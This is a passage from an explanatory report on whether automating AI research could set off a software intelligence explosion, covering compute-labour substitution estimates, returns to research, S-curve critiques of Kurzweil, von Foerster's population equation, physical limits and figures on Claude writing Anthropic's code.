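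This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift, so its elasticity between cars and drivers is zero. A power station that can burn either gas or oil has a very high elasticity between the two fuels. More exactly, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

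The table shows how total research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no computing power, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

| Number of researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | ×1.33 | ×1.41 | ×1.46 |
| 10 times as many | ×1.8 | ×3.2 | ×4.3 |
| 100 times as many | ×1.98 | ×10 | ×30 |
| 900 times as many | ×2.0 | ×30 | ×240 |

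If the elasticity is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double a company's effort, but if it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. An automated workforce could therefore add a great deal or fairly little, depending on the elasticity, which made little difference when companies were only doubling their staff.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The longest series runs from 2014 to 2024, and there are 27 observations in all. If companies keep their costs down, the way they adjust computing power per employee as prices change reveals the elasticity.

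They tried two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs are labour and raw computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it per employee by more than the change in price. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It assumes that a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one, so experiments have to grow along with the models. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as would be expected if researchers could not replace them. The estimated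 elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments cannot substitute for each other at all.

If the elasticity is above 1, computing power does not prevent a software intelligence explosion, and whether one happens depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as the technology advances. In that case human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

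They have reason to doubt the first version, because the result changed completely when they took the size of training runs into account. That should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. The first estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of computing power, and a different method lowers it to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

But the second estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on how much computing power companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, each company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input that the second version is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio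 changed over time. The size of the ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its computing power for research and development on final training runs and the other 90 per cent on experiments.

The idea behind the second version may still be right. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Experiments that use little computing power may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might help them do it better.

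The effect of a low elasticity also depends on how a company uses better algorithms. If they halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many automated researchers. Both inputs then grow together, and a low elasticity slows progress much less. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out by assuming that the frontier advances with every gain in efficiency, so a frontier experiment never needs less computing power.

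### Algorithms that need larger models

A fixed stock of computers could also hold back progress because many better algorithms show their full benefit only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a roughly 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6.

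Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. Once a company stops adding computers, capability stops rising, even if automated researchers keep discovering better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this dependence may be weaker than the historical record suggests, because companies were building larger models every year and had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well without more computing power. If so, a company that could no longer expand its computing power would start looking for such algorithms and might find many.

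### An experiment on computing budgets

Ho and Whitfill recommend randomised experiments. These could measure the elasticity directly if an AI company randomly varied both the labour and the experimental computing power of its teams, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Randomising the amounts would keep the results from simply reflecting a habit of giving the best teams the most computers. Such an experiment would be expensive, though it would cost less with AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

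The survey would probably not settle much, because few managers could reliably tell a 33 per cent increase in research effort from a 46 per cent one. In the table above, those are the effects of doubling the number of researchers when the elasticity is 0.5 and 2 respectively. With a hundred times as many researchers, effort rises by a factor of 2 at the lower elasticity and 30 at the higher. No company can enlarge its human teams a hundredfold for a trial, but it can do so with AI agents, so the version with AI labour is more informative as well as cheaper.

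To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, a company would also have to repeat the trial at several model sizes and check whether discoveries made with small budgets still worked in its largest models. Only the leading companies have enough computing power to do this.

### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, focuses on the tasks left to people. The usual research equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all, no matter how many copies of it are running.

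In this model, AI can improve in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do. Unlike in everyday usage, an AI that writes better code with the same computing power counts as more efficient, not more capable. The number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed.

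Better efficiency alone fails because, as Aghion, Jones and Jones argued, the tasks left to people hold everything else back. If AI could do nine-tenths of the tasks with unlimited computing power, and tasks could not substitute for one another at all, research output would be at most ten times what people produce alone, as in the speed-up formula. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times.

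Better capability alone cannot keep up the pace of progress, because it adds no workers. Computers that can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers still run only 1,000, whether those researchers cover half of the tasks or nearly all of them. As improvements get harder to find, the same number of researchers makes slower progress.

Each condition has its own version of r:

Efficiency returns = λη/β

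Capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

λ and β have the same meaning as in the research equation. η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of the technology rises by 1 per cent, μ is the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the smaller one eventually sets the pace.

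Tadepalli estimates both from recent growth rates. Efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Tadepalli bases this estimate mainly on the falling cost of running a model, which researchers who estimated r earlier had to infer from the cost of training.

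Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task they succeed at half the time had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, then uses the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite to convert longer tasks into a larger share of research. By this calculation, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people, and capability returns are 3.45.

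Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Above 1 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% of draws |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% of draws |
| Both | | | 49% of draws |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The comparison between the two conditions is more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. They alone prevent an explosion in 37 per cent of draws, compared with 7 per cent for capability returns, and both fall short in the remaining 7 per cent.

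Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do. The central figure is an average of four estimates that disagree widely. The most relevant estimate, based on the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, would give efficiency returns of 1.36 if used alone. The gains in Gundlach's study that do not depend on scale would give about 0.1.

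The capability estimate is further above the threshold, but the evidence for it is also weak. The figure for how common long tasks are relies on only 15 tasks in METR's suite, none with a measured length above 18.5 hours. The suite's tasks are also clearly defined and automatically scored, whereas a researcher may spend months on a question without knowing what a good answer would look like. But the result does not depend much on how well tasks can replace one another. Even with an elasticity of zero, capability returns are about 1.35.

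The model includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers, not the computing power for training new models or running experiments, so it does not settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Tadepalli does, however, calculate how fast research inputs have grown if experimental computing power is counted among them. Using that rate lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, which changes the result from a borderline explosion to a fizzle.

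Other omissions could make the model underestimate how much progress speeds up. It always leaves some tasks to people, so it cannot represent full automation, and it does not separately account for AI that chooses research directions better than any person could.

### Checking, coordinating and waiting

Even when an AI system can do a task, people may need to check the result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives the feedback loop a reproduction number, which must exceed 1 for gains to amplify, like k in Yudkowsky's reactor example. The number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of the boost that survives review, testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder. If the number would be 1.5 with the whole boost surviving, it falls to 0.9 when only 60 per cent survives. This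 fraction could shrink as output grows, because AI agents can produce proposals faster than people can read them.

More research does not remove the wait for a successor system either. In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain grows by at most half every six months, however much research the company does in that time.

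The work may also become harder to divide as the number of researchers grows. Standard growth models hold λ, the benefit of adding researchers, constant even when there are already millions of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible but still considers a technological explosion probable.

Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain difficult to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

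### Training data

Language models learn first from text collected from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Examples written by experts can fill some of the gap, but people may struggle to demonstrate skills they do not have.

Developers have partly got round this by letting models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. In biology, feedback often has to come from slower and more expensive laboratory work.

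It is therefore less clear than the projection suggests whether data would hold back the feedback loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues report an argument that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of internet text and more expensive material for later training. They think filtering is probably a one-time gain, but AI systems could help produce later training material and the environments in which models practise. They also cite a study by Ho and colleagues (2024), which found that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If that continued, models would learn more from a fixed supply of data each year.

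The most likely effect may be uneven acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, because the results are easy to check, while abilities that depend on scarce data improve slowly. The feedback loop would then run at full strength inside AI companies without producing comparable gains elsewhere.

### When hardware research joins the loop

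Computing power is a fixed input only if the self-improvement loop consists only of software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

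Two feedback loops can together accelerate growth even if neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.8 per cent and the speed of chip progress by 0.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips raises the speed of chip progress by 0.8 per cent and the speed of software progress by 0.3 per cent. If only software improves, the speed of its progress rises by a smaller percentage than its level, so its percentage growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 per cent, the speed of progress in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so both percentage growth rates rise.

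A simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, produced a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was. Tasks that resisted automation did not overturn this result as long as automation advanced fast enough, a condition that resembles Tadepalli's on capability. The simulation shows that a strong software loop might need little help from other sectors, but it starts with software research already fully automated.

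If researchers and experiments really are inseparable, including hardware in the feedback loop means that a shortage of computers would no longer stop the acceleration, but would tie its pace to chip production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for making more chips. These estimates are qualitative judgements rather than calculations. If they are roughly right, the loop most likely to keep accelerating is also one of the slowest to complete a generation, because new factories must be built first.

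## Limits to growth: S-curves, past extrapolations and physical bounds

Populations, economies and computers have all had long periods of self-reinforcing, accelerating growth. Advocates of the singularity see these periods as evidence that acceleration is normal and will continue. Critics reply that such growth always turns out to follow an S-curve, climbing steeply and then leveling off, like the logistic column in the first section.

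### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the best-known argument from history. The essay treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that both speed up because each stage uses the abilities of the previous stage to produce the next.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) claims that the pace of technological progress doubles every decade. By his estimate, progress in the twentieth century equaled about 20 years at the pace of 2000, and progress in the twenty-first will equal about 20,000 years at that pace.

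The larger figure can be reproduced by adding ten years at twice the pace of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, which gives 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate. If the pace rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total is about 14,800. By 2026, the pace should have reached about six times that of 2000. But nobody has a unit for technological progress in general, so the claim can only be tested on something narrower.

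Kurzweil's main example is the computing power that a dollar buys. It doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by about 2005. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the same book, explains this with a simple model. Better knowledge of how to build computers makes them more powerful, and more powerful computers add to that knowledge faster. This produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, growth becomes double exponential and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

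The appendix also considers a stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, but this leads to a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil rejects this model because a finite world could not yield infinite knowledge, as he argued in the 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, and because the double exponential fits the past data. The singularity in his book is therefore a period of extreme but finite growth.

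The appendix gives a formula fitted to twentieth-century data, so the double exponential can be tested. The formula predicts that 1,000 dollars would buy 10 million billion calculations a second in about 2023, with a doubling time of about 11 months. At the start of that year, Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card cost 1,599 dollars and performed about 83 trillion standard 32-bit calculations a second, about 200 times fewer per dollar than predicted. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI models can use reduces the shortfall to between 10 and 50 times. Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year implies a doubling time of 2.3 years. Growth has remained exponential, but its doubling time has lengthened instead of shortening as the formula predicted.

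### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil also relies on a chart in which turning points from the Big Bang to the internet arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the data for one version of it and later became one of the law's main critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis describes combining 302 events from more than a dozen timelines into 28 milestones, and admits weaknesses in the data. One timeline came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

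Modis fitted two curves to the milestones. The exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. The logistic curve predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. Twenty years later, Modis found in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones the exponential required had appeared. People would certainly have noticed a new one every six days, so the exponential fit failed. The logistic curve is harder to judge. Modis suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology, but someone else might say it arrived with the AI systems of the 2020s.

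Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that a hyperbola fits the milestones almost perfectly and reaches infinity in 2029. A list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027, although the two lists share only one milestone with roughly the same name and date. Korotayev concludes that evolution on Earth has followed a simple mathematical law for billions of years, and expects change to start slowing around the singularity date.

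The agreement may simply reflect that people remember recent history in more detail. In Korotayev's equation, the number of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the years remaining until the singularity. Someone who lists events from 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago, each half as old as the one before, gets the same equation with a singularity in the present. People could produce such a list in any century. Modis also raises this possibility, after an acquaintance said that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. If so, this undermines the logistic fit as much as the exponential, because both use the same events.

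In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann chooses different events and finds a slowdown. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology. He supports the comparison with child mortality, which fell by 80 per cent in industrialised countries during his grandmother's lifetime. But that fall left only a fifth of the original deaths to prevent, so progress on this measure has to slow down whatever happens to technology.

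### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that the overall trend can continue because a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. Computing went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens. In *There will be no singularity extended* (2011), Modis adds that growth is slow in the gaps between the smaller curves. The first claim is hard to dispute over a long enough period, but it leaves open when the larger curve will flatten. The second yields definite forecasts, several of which have failed. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population,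 with about a decade of slow growth before the next rise. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online, and there had been no such slowdown.

Modis also tries to cap how much growth is left. He argues that a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth cannot yet have a serious effect on society, so a trend that is already transforming society can grow only about tenfold more. Computing is a counterexample. Personal computers were already changing office work in 1995, when a leading processor had 5.5 million transistors. By 2021, a single piece of silicon could hold about ten thousand times as many.

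Modis also argues that product lifetimes get shorter as a technology nears exhaustion, so frequent AI releases, usually taken as a sign of acceleration, would instead suggest that a limit is close. In his model, a product line whose versions change three times as often as at its midpoint has used up about 87 per cent of its potential. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, taking Windows XP, the longest-lived version, as the midpoint. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. Release intervals are about equally unreliable for predicting a ceiling and detecting an explosion.

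Transistor counts have passed a limit predicted in 2012, but their growth has slowed. Modis predicted that year that Moore's law would continue for at most three more doublings, or less than an eightfold increase. Intel's largest processor then had about 3 billion transistors, so the limit was about 25 billion. The chip with 114 billion transistors that Thorstad cites consists of two joined pieces of silicon, each with more than twice that limit. Nvidia's leading AI chip had 80 billion transistors in 2022. Its successor, announced two years later, had 208 billion on two pieces of silicon, so each piece held only 30 per cent more than the earlier chip, compared with the 100 per cent that Moore's law would have required. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect the law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has.

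Nordmann complains that enthusiasts extend Moore's law indefinitely and then apply it to unrelated fields. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and in 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts expected these interfaces to reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the technique required intense concentration, which faster electronics would not change. The forecast failed, but by 2023 implanted electrodes had let two paralysed people turn attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Researchers had got round the problem with a different method, as Kurzweil would expect, but nobody could have predicted the timing from a trend line.

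### The equation that sent population to infinity

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the most famous failed extrapolation of this kind in *Science* in November 1960. In their equation, the world's population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When the day came, UA.News reported the prediction's failure in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026).

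In most species, crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population could become better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population, which gives:

N = K/τ<sup>k</sup>

N is the population and τ is the number of years left until the singularity. They fitted the equation to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, and got a K of 179 billion, a k of 0.990 and a singularity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The typical error was about 7 per cent. Because k is close to 1, the population doubles each time the number of years left halves.

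The table compares the equation, using these constants, with United Nations figures for the middle of each year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The equation's population figure was about 14 per cent too high for 2000 and more than three and a half times too high for 2020. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says the population stopped following the equation in about 1993, after the equation had beaten many demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population slightly above the equation's figure in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date.

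But the match in the early 1990s is misleading. Population growth had peaked at over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and Korotayev dates the departure from the hyperbola to the early 1970s. By 1993 the equation implied growth of 3 per cent a year, while the actual rate was about 1.5 per cent. The population had been above the curve, but the curve was rising faster and caught up at about that time. The totals therefore matched about twenty years after the equation had stopped describing how the population grew.

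The equation also ignored the length of a human generation, which would have limited growth long before the population reached infinity. To match the equation in 2020, the population would have had to grow by more than 15 per cent in a year, which would have required about two-thirds of all women of childbearing age to give birth.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he used the equation to attract attention. His paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would reduce the average family to just over two children. The average woman now has about that many, although no worldwide mechanism of this kind exists. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

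### Why population growth was hyperbolic, and what stopped it

The acceleration was real, even though the equation failed. Human population grew super-exponentially over the long run, although Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* argues that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows that way. The economist Michael Kremer traced the pattern back a million years in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

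Kremer explained this with a feedback loop between people and ideas. A larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster. Better technology produces more food, which in a society close to subsistence supports more people instead of making everyone richer. The larger population then makes still more inventions. If doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate of technology, and population keeps pace with technology, population growth is hyperbolic.

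Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from Africa, Asia and Europe, which stayed connected. By about 1500, the regions that had the most land and people when they were separated had the most advanced technology, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking is what Kremer's theory predicts, although five regions are a small sample and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

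The loop broke when better technology stopped leading to more people. As incomes rose and child mortality fell, families chose to have fewer children, and economic growth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. More researchers still produced more ideas, but the number of potential researchers no longer rose automatically with technology.

Alexander (2019) argues in *1960*, a self-described very speculative essay, that AI might repair the broken link. If money can buy AI researchers, a richer society can have more of them without anyone deciding to have more children. This is the same loop as in the standard model of automated research, with computers in place of food. The population record is poor evidence that AI must follow the same path, since the step that failed depended on how people plan their families. It is better evidence that a feedback loop can run for thousands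 of years and then fail at one step within a few decades, and the 24 population estimates did not indicate which step that would be.

### How efficient computers could become

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion, including the best possible chips and algorithms of a given kind, the available training data, the available matter and energy, and the limits of intelligence itself. A weakness in the system that started the explosion could also stall it earlier. The lowest ceiling matters most, but a system that finds a new kind of chip or algorithm can replace one ceiling with a higher one.

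The most basic limit on hardware concerns energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each 16-bit operation, or about 240 million times that minimum. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy for those erasures. In principle, a computer that never erased information could avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

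Conventional silicon chips will probably stop improving well before Landauer's limit, because they also lose energy in their wires and through leaking transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that such chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as they were then, which is seven or eight doublings. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about future wiring and transistors.

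The brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is evidence that other kinds of hardware could be more energy-efficient. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what the brain does would take 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, and that simulating its neurons in detail would take 10<sup>19</sup>. Those figures would make the brain between 350 and 350,000 times as energy-efficient as an H100. The range is wide because little is known about what the brain computes.

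Transistors are also approaching a limit on how small they can get. Names such as "3-nanometre" no longer refer to any actual dimension. The gate that switches such a transistor on and off is still more than ten nanometres long, or at least 40 silicon atoms. Halving that length twice would bring it close to the size at which electrons leak through the barrier even when the transistor is off. Those two halvings would fit 16 times as many transistors into the same area if everything else on the chip shrank in proportion.

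Stacking transistors in layers, as Kurzweil proposed, avoids that problem but makes heat harder to remove. An H100 gives off nearly 90 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as the ring of an electric cooker. Ten such layers, each using the same power, would give off ten times as much heat through the same surface. Three-dimensional chips can therefore continue the trend only as far as each operation uses less energy or engineers find better ways to cool them.

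More chips can make up for a lack of better ones, but this has limits too. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 9,000 times as much energy as humanity uses. Ord notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. Even if a civilisation expanded at nearly the speed of light, the volume within its reach would grow only with the cube of time, so its resources could not keep growing exponentially. After a thousand years of expansion, doubling that volume would take another 260 years.

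### The best possible algorithm

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how much an algorithm can still be improved. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no intelligence could reduce its worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 2.5 per cent.

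No such proof exists for training AI, so estimates of the remaining room for improvement are educated guesses. Forethought estimates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (tenfold improvements), combining two gaps. The first is the gap in learning efficiency between AI that has just become able to automate research and a human. Davidson and Houlden assume that training such a system takes about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning. That leaves four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six.

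Davidson and Houlden estimate the second distance, from human learning to the best possible learning, by multiplying seven gains. The largest comes from more data. A brain has far more connections than it has experiences to learn from, and by the rules that work for language models, this makes its learning 10 to 100,000 times less efficient than it could be. Better and more relevant material, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, improved learning algorithms and closer coordination each contribute a factor of 3 to 300. Together the seven gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap.

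The extremes of 4 and 14 occur only if all seven guesses are at their lowest or highest values at once. If the guesses are independent, about nine in ten combinations fall between 6.5 and 11.5, but that narrower range is no more reliable than the guesses themselves. The largest historical improvement Davidson and Houlden found was a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Their estimate therefore extends at least four orders of magnitude beyond anything they found.

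### Problems that intelligence cannot solve

Even an ideal reasoner has to run experiments to learn facts it cannot deduce. It could also lose a game if its opponent starts with a large enough advantage. Ord adds that some systems are chaotic, so small errors in what the reasoner knows grow until they ruin its predictions.

If an error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. In the real atmosphere, errors on small scales grow faster, so meteorologists think detailed forecasts more than about two weeks ahead may be impossible. Predicting other intelligent agents can be just as hard, especially if they are trying to be unpredictable.

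These limits would prevent a superintelligence from being all-knowing, but they do not obviously stop AI from improving AI, since designing a better training method does not require predicting next year's weather. The limits matter more for what a very intelligent system could do in the world. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end only in omniscience or perfect rationality.

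### Why a distant ceiling still allows an explosion

How much a ceiling restricts growth depends on how far away it is. Suppose capability (A) grows at a rate of A²/10, like the hyperbola in the first section, but that rate is multiplied by (1 − A/K), as in logistic growth, where K is the ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
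| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 99.8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

All three runs are S-curves, and none becomes infinite. At year 9 they differ by less than 20 per cent, but by year 11 the highest is about 10,000 times the lowest. Early growth is therefore almost useless for predicting the ceiling.

Modis's own work shows how badly curve-fitting handles this problem, because his fits to world population over different periods give completely different ceilings. An S-curve fitted to the population since the time of Christ gave him a ceiling of 1,750 billion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. (He also puts the population at 23 per cent of its ceiling, which would make the ceiling about 26 billion, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) His fit to the twentieth century alone levels off during the twenty-first.

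Thorstad uses world population to argue that rapid growth often has a modest outcome, so past growth alone cannot show that AI would keep growing quickly. That is right, but population growth had a modest outcome because the population was already near its limit. In 1975 it could grow only about 2.5-fold before reaching its projected peak. At the low end of Forethought's range, software could still improve a millionfold. If that is correct, the total improvement would be large even if progress eventually levelled off.

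A limit can slow growth long before a system reaches it. In Forethought's model, r declines as software improves, and progress starts to slow once r falls below 1. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, this happens a sixth of the way there, when software has improved about 70-fold and almost all the possible improvement is still to come. If r starts at 2.4, progress keeps accelerating until software has improved about 2.6 million-fold. How much of the growth comes quickly therefore depends on how steeply returns fall on the way to the limit, and there is even less evidence about that than about the limit.

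## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were using their own models to help build the next ones, and both had published figures on how much of the work the models did. Most of those figures cover individual steps, such as writing code or running experiments, and very few measure how fast the models themselves improve.

### Code written by Claude

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released Claude Code, which lets the model edit and run programs instead of only suggesting lines for an engineer to paste. The 80 per cent figure excludes scripts and experimental code, and company leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more with those included. These figures count lines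 of code, so they don't measure how many of the decisions Claude made. An engineer may work out what a program has to do and reject two bad versions without typing any of the code in the third.

The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts the quantity of code and not its quality.

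Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Since no one would have spent four years on it, the company did not save four years of research. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* summarises an earlier staff study, in which 27 per cent of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

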